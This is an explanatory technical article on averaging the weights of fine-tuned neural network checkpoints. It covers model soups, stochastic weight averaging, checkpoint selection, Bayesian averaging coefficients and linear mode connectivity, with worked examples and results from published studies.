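# The research behind weighted averaging of fine-tuned checkpoints for instruction tuning

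## What is averaged, and what is the average for?

Weight averaging combines several trained versions of a neural network into one. Each version is a long list of numbers, and the method takes the mean of these lists, position by position. The result is a list of the same length that can be run as a model. Researchers have applied the method to image classifiers and language models, including language models being trained to act as assistants. Some researchers count every version equally, while others give a larger share to versions that fit the data better. Bayesian statistics provides one account of how large that share should be.

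### Parameters, loss and fine-tuning

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a computational system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model does this by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers in the network that are set during training. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion of them. Engineers usually call most of these numbers "weights", hence the name weight averaging. A model's share in an average is also called a weight, and the term "averaging coefficient" avoids confusing the two.

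Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. For language models, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The training program averages the loss over a batch of text, calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower that average, and moves them all a small step that way. It then repeats the process with the next batch.

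In pretraining, developers run this procedure on enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but poor at doing what a user asks. In an example Jurafsky and Martin take from early work on GPT, a model asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old replied with a similar request about the theory of gravity. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained parameters on a smaller, more specific dataset. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and good responses, often tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The pairs come from human writers, from a stronger model that supplies the responses, or from loops in which a model improves on its own earlier data (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm*).

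The loss in instruction tuning is the same as in pretraining, except that only the tokens of the response count:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(response token | instruction, earlier response tokens)

θ stands for all the parameters, and N is the total number of response tokens in the dataset. Han and colleagues divide by N rather than by the number of examples, to avoid a bias from response length.

Suppose the instruction asks who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, and the response is two tokens, "Marie" and "Curie". Model A assigns them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and model B assigns them 0.25 and 0.4 (the figures are invented). Model A's losses are 0.69 and 0.51, which average 0.60 per token. Model B's average loss is 1.15.

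Papers often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. For A it is e^0.60, or about 1.8, and for B about 3.2. Lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over four tokens at every step would have a perplexity of exactly 4, so perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the probability is spread over. Jurafsky and Martin define it equivalently as the inverse of the probability of the whole text, normalised by its length. They caution against comparing models with different tokenizers, but this rarely affects checkpoints fine-tuned from one pretrained model, which normally share a tokenizer.

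### Why there are many checkpoints and one survivor

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's parameters at one point in training. Teams that fine-tune a model often end up with many checkpoints. They save the model at intervals during a run and repeat the run with other settings, such as a different learning rate (which controls the size of each update to the parameters) or a different random seed (the number that fixes, among other things, the order of the training examples). They then have to decide what to do with these checkpoints.

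*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes the conventional approach, which is to score every model on a validation set (data held back from training), keep the best and discard the rest. One of the paper's experiments with image models illustrates the weakness of this approach. CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and text, was fine-tuned 72 times with different settings. The two best models scored 80.38% and 79.89% on ImageNet, the standard test of image classification. On five other test sets, with somewhat different kinds of pictures, the same two models averaged 47.83% and 43.87%, respectively. This gap of about four percentage points was much larger than the half-point gap on ImageNet, and its size could not have been predicted from the ImageNet scores.

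Accuracy also depends on when training stops. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, collected 75 fine-tuning runs, most of them on mathematical problems, using language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and at the end of each run, 1,038 in all. The median accuracy gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points.

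Neither rule for choosing a checkpoint clearly beat taking the last one. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave models that were on average 0.76 points less accurate than the last checkpoint of the same run. Choosing by lowest perplexity would have given the same result, since loss and perplexity rank checkpoints identically. Another rule, which needs more compute, has each checkpoint generate answers to the validation questions and keeps the most accurate one. On 60 mathematical runs, with roughly 300 validation examples each, this rule beat selection by loss, but its gain over the last checkpoint was 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35.

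A further test by Chang and colleagues suggests why. They split the test questions in half, picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and scored it on both. It was 1.33 points ahead of the last checkpoint on the questions used to pick it and 0.05 points ahead on the others, so most of its apparent lead was specific to the questions used to pick it. These runs used little data, and the results varied a good deal between configurations, but a separate set of 12 runs on commonsense questions showed the same pattern.

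Averaging is attractive here because nobody has to identify the best checkpoint, and because it makes some use of training the team has already done. Comparing selection rules cannot show whether the average is better than the last checkpoint.

### The average and its ingredients

Let θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_K be the parameters of K checkpoints. Their weighted average is

θ̄ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_Kθ_K = Σ w_k θ_k, with every w_k ≥ 0 and Σ w_k = 1

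The numbers w_k are the averaging coefficients. If a parameter is 0.20 in one checkpoint and 0.40 in another, and the coefficients are 0.75 and 0.25, that parameter is 0.25 in the averaged model. The same calculation gives the value of every other parameter, of which there may be billions. As Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, the checkpoints must have the same architecture, because otherwise their parameters would not correspond.

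Setting every w_k to 1/K gives the plain mean. Setting one coefficient to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the conventional practice of keeping a single checkpoint, so selection is an extreme case of weighting. Because the coefficients are non-negative and sum to 1, each averaged parameter lies between its lowest and highest values across the checkpoints. Some methods allow negative coefficients and so can move outside that range, which is extrapolation rather than averaging in the ordinary sense.

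The same formula covers three rather different pools of checkpoints.

The simplest pool consists of checkpoints from a single training run. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025), which studies pretraining rather than fine-tuning, reports that task scores often fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. It replaces the latest checkpoint with the equal average of the last 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20. These checkpoints require no extra training, only storage, and they closely resemble one another because each continues from the one before.

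A pool can also come from separate runs that start from the same pretrained model and use the same data, but with different seeds or settings. The 72 versions of CLIP are such a pool, and their average is called a model soup. Each additional checkpoint requires a full fine-tuning run, although a team that was searching for good settings anyway will already have the checkpoints.

Finally, the checkpoints may come from runs on different data. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) uses 12 publicly available fine-tuned checkpoints for each base model. Those for one small Llama model include versions for instruction following, multilingual text, mathematics, coding and safety, and one that, judging by its name, evaluates offers on the television programme *Shark Tank*. *Soro* (2026), which presents a chatbot for Tajik, averages only two checkpoints,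 the developers' own instruction-tuned one and the public instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3. The developers tried weights from 5% to 90% for Gemma.

The purpose of averaging depends on which checkpoints are averaged. Checkpoints from one run, or from separate runs on the same data, are repeated attempts at a single task. Developers average them in the hope that their errors partly cancel, and it makes sense to ask which attempt is more likely to be good. When the runs use different data, the aim is usually to combine abilities, and each coefficient expresses how much of an ability the developer wants. Asking whether the coding model or the Tajik model is more likely to be correct is then not very useful. A Bayesian reading of the coefficients therefore suits repeated attempts much better than combinations of abilities.

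### One model to run, or K

An ensemble, an older way to use several models together, runs all K models on the same input and combines their outputs, for instance by averaging their next-token probabilities or taking a majority vote over their answers. With five checkpoints of 8 billion parameters each, an ensemble has 40 billion parameters to store and run for every answer, while the weighted average has 8 billion. Wortsman and colleagues note that both methods require the same amount of training, so averaging saves memory and compute only when the model is in use, which is when a widely used model consumes most of its compute.

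But averaging models' weights is not equivalent to averaging their outputs. For example, a toy network with two parameters, a and b, multiplies its input by a and then by b. One copy has a = 1 and b = 4, and the other has a = 4 and b = 1. Both multiply the input by 4, so an ensemble that averages their outputs does too. Averaging their weights gives a network with a = b = 2.5, which multiplies the input by 6.25.

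If the copies are closer together, at (2.0, 2.1) and (2.1, 2.0), each multiplies by 4.2 and the averaged network multiplies by 4.2025. Distance between the parameters is only part of what matters in a real network, but the example shows why averaging can fail badly in one case and be almost harmless in another. Song and Zheng consider a shared pretrained starting point the most important condition for success in language models, since fine-tuning usually moves the parameters only slightly from it.

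### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule describes how data should change the probabilities that someone assigns to competing explanations. The prior is the probability of an explanation before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the data if the explanation is true. The posterior is the probability of the explanation after seeing the data.

Models A and B from the Nobel Prize example can serve as the explanations, with the response "Marie Curie" as the data. Multiplying the token probabilities gives A a likelihood of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and B a likelihood of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. For two candidates the rule reads

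posterior of A = (prior of A × likelihood of A) / (prior of A × likelihood of A + prior of B × likelihood of B)

With no initial preference, both priors are 0.5, so the posterior of A is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75 and that of B is 0.25. If someone had good reason to distrust A and gave it a prior of 0.2, the same response would raise it only to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.08), or about 0.43. The calculation assumes that either A or B produced the text. This assumption is convenient but false for language models, which has consequences when the rule is applied to real checkpoints.

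A posterior of 0.75 for model A describes how strongly to believe in that model, and the standard Bayesian procedure would use it to weight A's predictions against B's. Posterior probabilities are never negative and sum to one, as averaging coefficients must, so 0.75 could also be used as A's weight in a parameter average. Bayes' rule alone does not justify that use. As the toy network shows, averaging parameters can give quite different behavior from averaging predictions.

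Why averaging parameters works at all, given that networks are not linear, is a separate question from how to set the coefficients. The first question would remain even if every coefficient were equal, and its answer has to do with where fine-tuned checkpoints lie in relation to one another. *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging* (2025) sets the coefficients by each checkpoint's loss or training step, and a posterior probability would be another candidate. Evidence that averaging helps does not show that unequal coefficients help, since the plain mean may already provide the whole benefit. The results of Chang and colleagues give a specific reason for caution about weighting by loss. In their runs, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was on average less accurate than the last one, but weighting by loss would have given it the largest coefficient.

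## What does averaging checkpoints from one training run achieve?

Averaging checkpoints from a single run mainly removes noise. Each training step uses a small random batch of data, so the parameters keep fluctuating instead of settling, and the mean of several checkpoints is usually closer to the center of the fluctuations than any one checkpoint. The gain depends on how noisy the run still is when it ends. Many runs have little noise left by then because the developers have lowered the learning rate.

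### From stochastic approximation to neural networks

Statisticians met this problem decades earlier in stochastic approximation, the search for the minimum of a function through noisy measurements. The procedure uses each measurement to choose the direction of its next step. If the steps are large, noise moves the estimate around a lot; if they are too small for the curvature of the function, progress can be very slow. *General Bounds and Finite-Time Improvement for the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm* credits David Ruppert (1988) and Boris Polyak (1990) with a remedy for slow progress, which is to keep the steps fairly large and report the mean of the positions visited instead of the last one.

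Polyak and Juditsky (1992), in *Acceleration of stochastic approximation by averaging*, proved that this procedure converges at the highest possible rate for a variety of classical problems. The steps still have to shrink, but more slowly than 1/n, where n counts the steps, as Kushner and Yang (1993) loosely put it in *Stochastic approximation with averaging of the iterates*. Dippon and Renz (1997), in *Weighted Means in Stochastic Approximation of Minima*, showed that a related procedure with weighted averages lets the user reach the optimal rate without knowing in advance how weakly the function curves.

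Joachim Utans proposed averaging the weights of neural networks in a 1996 workshop paper, *Weight Averaging for Neural Networks and Local Resampling Schemes*. He wanted to replace an ensemble with something that needed less computation. His networks were trained on resampled versions of one dataset, so his method is closer to a model soup than to Polyak and Ruppert's method.

Machine translation made checkpoint averaging routine. Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer in 2017, suggested averaging the last 20 checkpoints, saved ten minutes apart. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018) reports slightly better results from checkpoints an hour apart, though without a significance test. Averaging usually gained about 0.2 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation, and more than 1 point in some setups. *Revisiting Checkpoint Averaging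 for Neural Machine Translation* (Gao, Herold and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that the best translation results required averaging, and found little benefit in methods more elaborate than the simple mean.

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) changes the training run as well as averaging its checkpoints. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers normally for about three quarters of the usual time. They then held the learning rate constant, saved a checkpoint after every pass over the data, and averaged the checkpoints with equal weight. In another version, the learning rate repeatedly fell and jumped back up, and they saved a checkpoint at each low point. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, SWA raised the accuracy of a 164-layer network from 78.49% to 79.77% for the same amount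 of training. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0.6 to 0.8 points, but the SWA models were trained for ten more passes over the data than the models they were compared with, so averaging may not explain the whole gain.

Many developers use an exponential moving average instead, which they update during training:

new average = (1 − a) × old average + a × latest checkpoint

If a is fixed at 0.1, the latest checkpoint has a coefficient of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081, and so on. Setting a to 1/t at the t-th checkpoint gives the equal mean. *Weight Averaging* (Vander Eeckt and Van hamme, 2022) shows this for speech recognition models. Izmailov and colleagues found that an exponential average over a run with a falling learning rate performed about as well as the run's final model.

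### The gain on a quadratic loss

Close to a minimum, a smooth loss is roughly a bowl. For a single parameter it is

L(θ) = L* + ½h(θ − θ*)²

where θ* is the optimum, L* the loss there, and h the curvature. Suppose checkpoint k sits at θ* + ε_k, and that the errors ε_k average zero, have variance σ² and have correlation ρ with one another. One checkpoint then has an expected excess loss of ½hσ². The error of an equal average of K checkpoints is the mean of their errors, with variance

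(1/K²) [Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²] = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

The first term in the bracket comes from the K individual errors and the second from pairs of errors. With K = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the variance is σ²(0.5 + 0.05) = 0.55σ², so the expected excess loss falls by 45%. The reduction would be 90% if the ten checkpoints were uncorrelated, and only 9% if their correlation were 0.9. The variance cannot fall below ρσ², however many checkpoints we average. At ρ = 0.5, ten checkpoints already give nine tenths of the possible reduction.

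Averaging neighbouring checkpoints helps less because they share most of their error. In plain gradient descent on this bowl with learning rate η, each step multiplies the distance from the optimum by 1 − ηh and adds fresh noise. Once the jitter is steady, two positions m steps apart have a correlation of (1 − ηh)^m. If ηh is 0.01, the correlation is 0.90 after ten steps, 0.37 after a hundred and 0.05 after three hundred. A real network has many directions with different curvatures, and in the flattest ones even widely spaced checkpoints share much of their error.

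Spacing checkpoints further apart also has a drawback, because the wider window includes checkpoints from when the model was worse. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* recommends averaging fewer checkpoints early in training, when the model is improving fast. Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, tested averaging on seven tasks, from translation to medical imaging, and found that a window of about 1% of total training worked best for reaching a target score quickly. A broad range of windows did nearly as well.

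One experiment by Izmailov and colleagues shows how much noise averaging can remove. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 at a constant learning rate for 300 passes over the data and averaged the checkpoints from pass 140 onwards. The individual checkpoints were about 65% accurate, but the averaged model was 81.7% accurate, slightly above the 80.8% that conventional training reached in 200 passes.

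### Averaging in place of a lower learning rate

In the same bowl, if the noise in each gradient has variance s², the variance of the parameter settles at about ηs²/(2h), so cutting the learning rate tenfold cuts this variance roughly tenfold. This is why developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. But a low rate also slows progress, and a run is awkward to extend once the rate has fallen. Averaging checkpoints gives a less noisy model while training continues at the high rate.

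The two are close even as arithmetic. Take four successive checkpoints, θ₀ to θ₃, and call the changes between them d₀, d₁ and d₂. The last checkpoint is θ₀ + d₀ + d₁ + d₂. The equal average is

θ̄ = θ₀ + ¾d₀ + ½d₁ + ¼d₂

All four checkpoints contain θ₀, three contain d₀, two contain d₁ and one contains d₂. Equal averaging therefore multiplies d₀, d₁ and d₂ by 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, much as a linear reduction of the learning rate would shrink later changes. *WSM* (2025) derives the coefficients that imitate other decreasing schedules.

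Ajroldi and colleagues tested checkpoint averaging on AlgoPerf, a benchmark with strong, heavily tuned baselines. With averaging, models reached the target scores in 78% of the usual steps on average, which cut computing time over the whole benchmark by an estimated 15%. At any point in training, the averaged model performed about as well as a run whose learning rate had fallen sooner. On a speech recognition model, averaging improved the final result substantially when the learning rate stayed high or fell by half, but when the rate fell to zero, the average and the final checkpoint performed nearly equally.

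Averaging without lowering the learning rate gave worse final models on every task except one, where the results varied widely. Ajroldi and colleagues conclude that an average that doesn't influence training cannot fully replace the learning-rate schedule. Schedule-free training, which *ScheduleFree+* (2026) extends to large language models, lets the average influence training by calculating each update at a point between the running average and the current parameters. The method performs extremely poorly without this mixing.

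Studies differ on whether averaging helps more at high learning rates. According to *Trajectory Soup* (2026), Sanyal and colleagues (2023) found that averaging brought larger gains in language-model pretraining when the rate was high and the checkpoints were far enough apart. Ajroldi and colleagues saw no special benefit at higher rates, but every run in their test lowered the rate to zero, which would have removed most of the noise before the end. The findings may therefore be compatible. For instruction tuning, they suggest that averaging late checkpoints helps little when a run ends with a learning rate near zero.

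### When the average beats the last checkpoint

On a quadratic loss there is an exact relation between the loss of the equal average and the losses of the checkpoints in it:

L(θ̄) = mean of L(θ_k) − ½h × mean of (θ_k − θ̄)²

The averaged model is therefore never worse than the checkpoints on average, and the gain grows with their spread and with the curvature. *QAM* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) credits Li and colleagues (2025) with a similar second-order account for pretraining.

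An average that beats the typical checkpoint may still be worse than the last one, though, which a developer could simply keep. Suppose a run without noise halves its distance from the optimum at every checkpoint, giving distances of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their average is 0.47, far worse than the last checkpoint's 0.125. Averaging helps when the checkpoints differ mainly because of noise, and it hurts when they differ because the model is still moving toward the optimum.

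This example also shows a flaw in the comparison with a lower learning rate. The formula for θ̄ shrinks changes calculated at the positions the run visited, but a run with a falling rate would have visited other positions, so its changes would have been different. The run in the example would have ended at 0.41 if its three steps had been scaled by ¾, ½ and ¼, whereas the average of its checkpoints is 0.47.

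Quadratic-Accurate Merging (QAM) chooses coefficients that close this gap. The rule is equivalent to tossing one coin per step, with a chance of heads equal to that step's scale. A checkpoint's coefficient is the probability that the number of heads equals the number of steps taken to reach it. For scales of ¾, ½ and ¼, the coefficients are 3/32, 13/32, 13/32 and 3/32, rather than the equal average's ¼ each, and the result is 0.41 as required. Wang and colleagues prove that this is the only rule based on the scales alone that works for every quadratic loss under plain gradient descent. For other losses, an exact rule is impossible in general, because two different losses can produce identical checkpoints but different endpoints under the lower rate.

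Averaging can reproduce that endpoint without producing a better model (in the example, 0.41 is still worse than 0.125), so its practical value has to be tested. Wang and colleagues merged public pretraining checkpoints of two language models, with 3 and 9 billion parameters, and scored the results on 15 tasks. QAM beat the latest checkpoint in 219 of 270 comparisons, and the best checkpoint for each task, picked with hindsight, in 147. The comparisons share two training runs and the same test questions, so they are far from 270 independent trials. Both runs also used a constant learning rate, the setting where averaging helps most.

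QAM's results against WSM's coefficients were mixed for short windows, but QAM scored higher in 57 of 72 comparisons for longer windows. Its largest leads were in mathematics and were partly due to a WSM merge that failed to generate proper answers.

### The flat-minimum explanation

Izmailov and colleagues gave another reason why averages do well on new data. The training loss and the test error have similar shapes as functions of the parameters, but are slightly shifted from each other. A model at the bottom of a narrow valley in the training loss may therefore be on a steep slope of the test error. The same shift does little harm to a model in the middle of a wide, flat region. They argue that ordinary training stops near the edge of such a region, and that averaging points around the edge gives a model closer to the middle.

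They tested this on CIFAR-100 by moving away from each solution in ten random directions. Training loss and test error both rose more slowly around the SWA model than around the conventionally trained one. They also plotted training loss and test error along the straight line between the two models. The conventional model lay near a steep rise in training loss. Its training loss was slightly lower than the SWA model's, but its test error was higher. If averaging only reduced noise on a single bowl, the SWA model would have had the lower training loss as well.

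The evidence is suggestive, but it does not show that flatness causes the better test results. The same paper cites Chaudhari and colleagues (2017), whose training method found wider minima than ordinary training without generalizing noticeably better, and Dinh and colleagues (2017), who argue that no known definition of sharpness can explain generalization on its own. One difficulty is that rescaling a network's weights can change how sharp it looks without changing its output. The toy network that multiplies its input by a and then by b multiplies by 4 both when a = b = 2 and when a = 0.1 and b = 40. Raising a by 0.1 changes the multiplier to 4.2 in the first case and 8 in the second, so the second network looks much sharper. Such rescaling is less likely to explain a difference in flatness between models from the same run, like those Izmailov and colleagues compared, but their plots still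 measure flatness in raw parameter distance.

### Averaging in language-model pretraining

SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging checkpoints as the last step in pretraining a 688-billion-parameter model. The developers averaged the last six checkpoints, giving more weight to the more recent ones. The checkpoints were 25 training steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, apart, so the window covered about 8 billion tokens. That is 0.1% of pretraining, whereas Ajroldi and colleagues got the best results on much smaller models with a window of about 1%. The learning rate was by then constant at a tenth of its peak, so there was probably still some noise for averaging to remove. SK Telecom says the averaged model reached a flatter position in the loss landscape and was consistently stronger than any of the six checkpoints, but its account of the merge includes neither a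 measurement of flatness nor the scores behind the comparison.

*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* reports results for a smaller model, with 13 billion parameters. Over the last fifth of its checkpoints, the model's overall score had a mean of 0.477 and a standard deviation of 0.006. Averaging checkpoints raised the mean to as much as 0.483 and lowered the standard deviation to 0.004. Answers to individual questions also switched less often between right and wrong, and larger averaging windows gave steadier results. Across seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, the larger ones did not fluctuate consistently less.

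The study also proves that averaging should steady the scores, assuming the checkpoints are close enough together that the score changes linearly between them. The averaged model then scores about the same as its checkpoints do on average, and successive averages differ little because they share most of their checkpoints. This explains the smaller fluctuations but predicts no rise in the mean score, which has to come from the curvature that a linear approximation leaves out.

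## Why can separately fine-tuned models be averaged?

Averaging separately fine-tuned models works mainly because they start from the same pretrained parameters and usually stay close to them. The models therefore remain in one region of low loss, and their average lies in that region too. Two networks trained from different random starting points rarely share such a region, so their average can be useless even if both networks are good.

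### Different parameters can compute the same function

Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units with weights 1 and −1. Each unit multiplies x by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. The first unit outputs x when x is positive, and the second outputs −x when x is negative, so the network computes |x|. A second network with weights −1 and 1 also computes |x|, because swapping the units does not change their sum. Averaging the two networks gives both units a weight of zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

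A layer of n units has n! orderings that all compute the same function, or about 3.6 million for ten units. Training doesn't favor any one ordering, so units that do the same job usually end up in different positions after different random starts. According to *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merging models trained from different bases requires neuron alignment, which means matching up the corresponding units first.

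A similar problem can arise with low-rank adapters, a cheap way to fine-tune large models. The training program leaves a pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W₀:

W = W₀ + BA

In the simplest case, B and A are single numbers. Suppose one run ends with the factors (1, 1) and another with (−1, −1). Both products are 1, so the two models are identical. Averaging the factors gives (0, 0), whose product is 0, and the averaged adapter does nothing. Averaging the products gives 1, which is correct. In general,

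½(b₁ + b₂) × ½(a₁ + a₂) = ¼(b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + b₁a₂ + b₂a₁)

The last two terms each multiply a factor from one run by a factor from the other, although the two were never trained together. In the example, each of these terms is −1, and they cancel the first two. Developers can avoid the problem by multiplying each adapter's factors together before averaging, which is equivalent to averaging the complete checkpoints. But the average of K products of rank r can have a rank as high as Kr, so it may no longer fit into an adapter as small as the originals.

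### Linear mode connectivity

The models on the straight line between two checkpoints θ_A and θ_B are

θ_α = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B, with α from 0 to 1

and the equal average is the one at α = ½. The loss barrier between the checkpoints is the largest value, over all α, of

L(θ_α) − [(1 − α)L(θ_A) + αL(θ_B)]

Two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights, so that the barrier is close to zero. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2018 finding that curved paths of low loss connect the solutions of separate training runs. Those paths don't show that the average will have low loss, because a weighted average of two models always lies on the straight line between them.

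Wortsman and colleagues summarise the experiments that linked this property to shared initial training. Frankle and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of networks on ImageNet from the same random parameters and with the same settings, changing only the order of the data. The interpolated models did no better than random guessing. When the two networks shared the first part of their training, averaging them did not reduce accuracy. Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) found that interpolating between two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained parameters produced a model at least as accurate as either of them.

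A plausible explanation is that early training determines what each unit does. On a hard task, two runs with identical starting parameters can still diverge if the order of the data differs. Fine-tuned models share all of their pretraining, and a short run at a low learning rate can do little to change the units' roles.

The property can still fail when the learning rate is too high. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP twice on ImageNet and mapped the loss on the plane through the pretrained model and the two fine-tuned ones. With learning rates of 0.00003 or lower, the loss formed a single basin, and its lowest point was away from all three models. When one of the runs used a rate of 0.0003, the error rose between the two fine-tuned models.

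Linear mode connectivity implies only that the average is not much worse than its ingredients. Any improvement has to come from the curvature of the basin. Suppose the loss is a bowl with curvature h in every direction, and the two models have moved the same distance r from the pretrained parameters, with an angle φ between their updates. The quadratic formula for the equal average then gives

mean loss of the two models − loss of their average = ¼hr²(1 − cos φ)

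Averaging two identical updates gains nothing, while averaging two perpendicular ones gains ¼hr². Wortsman and colleagues saw this pattern in accuracy when they averaged pairs of fine-tuned CLIP models. The wider the angle between two models, the more the averaged model tended to outperform the mean of their individual scores. Varying the seed, learning rate or data augmentation produced wider angles. A hyperparameter search already varies such settings, so it is a good source of models to average.

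### The three soup recipes

Wortsman and colleagues tested three ways to combine the models from a search. The uniform soup is the plain mean of all of them. The greedy soup, their main method, leaves some out:

1. Score every model on a validation set and sort them from best to worst.
2. Put the best model in the soup.
3. Add the next model provisionally, average everything in the soup equally, and score the result.
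4. Keep the new model if validation accuracy is at least as high as before, and otherwise remove it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to the end of the list and return the final average.

For example, suppose model A scores 80.0% alone, the average of A and B scores 80.4%, and the average of A, B and C scores 80.2%. The procedure keeps B and rejects C. If the average of A, B and D then scores 80.5%, the procedure keeps D too, and the three models have coefficients of ⅓ each. The greedy soup can't score below the best single model on the validation set, although it can on new data.

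The learned soup finds unequal coefficients by gradient descent:

1. Give every model a positive coefficient, with the coefficients summing to one.
2. Form the weighted average and calculate its loss on a batch of validation examples, after multiplying its outputs by a scale factor.
3. Adjust the coefficients and the scale factor to lower that loss.
4. Continue for three passes over the validation set.

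This requires all the models to be in memory at once, which makes it awkward for large networks. A variant learns separate coefficients for each layer. Other methods, such as the one in *Souper-Model* (2025), use benchmark results to choose which models to average and then weight them unequally.

### Accuracy on images

The main experiment used the 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP. Wortsman and colleagues chose the settings for each run at random, including a learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.0001 and 4 to 16 passes over the data. They held back about 2% of ImageNet's training images to build the soups, because researchers normally use the official validation set for testing. The second column of scores is the average over the five test sets with different kinds of pictures.

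| Method | ImageNet (%) | Five shifted test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Greedy soup, models in random order | 80.79 | 51.30 |
| Learned soup | 80.89 | 51.07 |
| Learned soup, by layer | 81.37 | 50.87 |

The greedy soup kept only 5 of the 72 models and gained 0.65 points on ImageNet and 2.92 points on the shifted sets. The uniform soup did best on the shifted sets but lost accuracy on ImageNet, probably because it included models trained at excessive learning rates. On ImageNet, learning one coefficient per model did no better than weighting a well-chosen subset equally, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the bad models. Learning separate coefficients for each layer added about a third of a point.

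The comparison on the shifted sets somewhat favors the soups, because the single model in the first row was the best on ImageNet but not on those sets. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later examined 70 of the same checkpoints. The best of them on the shifted sets scored 50.67% there, almost the same as the greedy soup, but only 78.11% on ImageNet. The soup has high accuracy on both, without the candidates having to be tested on shifted data.

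Gains were smaller for stronger models. ALIGN, another model pretrained on images and text, gained 0.5 points on ImageNet from a greedy soup of five of 12 models. For ViT-G, a very large image model, the greedy soup combined 14 of 58 models and reached 90.94%, a record at the time, compared with 90.72% for the single model that did best on the validation set. Average accuracy on the shifted sets rose from 84.38% to 85.02%.

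Each ViT-G model in the soup was an exponential moving average of the weights from its own run. A very slow-moving average generally gave the best single models, but a faster-moving one gave better soups. Averaging within a run and averaging across runs may remove some of the same error, which would explain why averaging across runs helped less when the models were already heavily smoothed.

Wortsman and colleagues also averaged pairs of models from opposite ends of a range of settings, such as the weakest and strongest image alteration. In most cases the average beat every individual model in the range. The main exceptions involved a learning rate of 0.0001, where a high barrier separated the two models.

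### Weaker results on text

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned five text models from the BERT and T5 families on four classification tasks: detecting paraphrases, judging whether one sentence follows from another, judging grammaticality and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They trained 32 versions of each model for each task. The greedy soup beat the best single version in 10 of the 20 combinations of model and task and matched it in the rest.

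Most of the gains were small. BERT-base improved from 61.0% to 61.7% on inference between sentences, which is only two more correct answers on a validation set of 277 examples. The largest gain on this task, for T5-large, was six answers. Wortsman and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and report scores on the validation sets. The greedy soup never scored below the best single model, as one would expect if its models had been chosen using the same examples.

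The uniform soups scored below the best single model in 19 of the 20 combinations and tied in the other. BERT-large fell from 92.2% to 50.8% on film reviews, about what random guessing would score. The learning rates in this search went up to 0.001, ten times the highest rate in the main CLIP search, so the pool probably contained models that had left the shared basin. A team averaging fine-tuned language models therefore can't assume that a common pretrained start is enough. Plotting the loss between pairs of checkpoints, or simply scoring the average, would reveal the problem.

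### Soups in continued pretraining

Separately trained language models can perform better together than alone, even if their parameters cannot be averaged. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models from scratch on the same 200 million tokens, with different starting parameters and data orders, and combined their outputs. Three models of 300 million parameters together had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained with the same regularisation method. Combining outputs works here because it does not require the models' units to correspond.

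Kim and colleagues also combined runs that did start from the same pretrained model. They continued training Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and averaged the outputs of eight such runs. The mean score on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.8% for one run to 40.6%. The runs had evidently learned partly different things, and because they started from the same model, averaging their parameters is more likely to work too.

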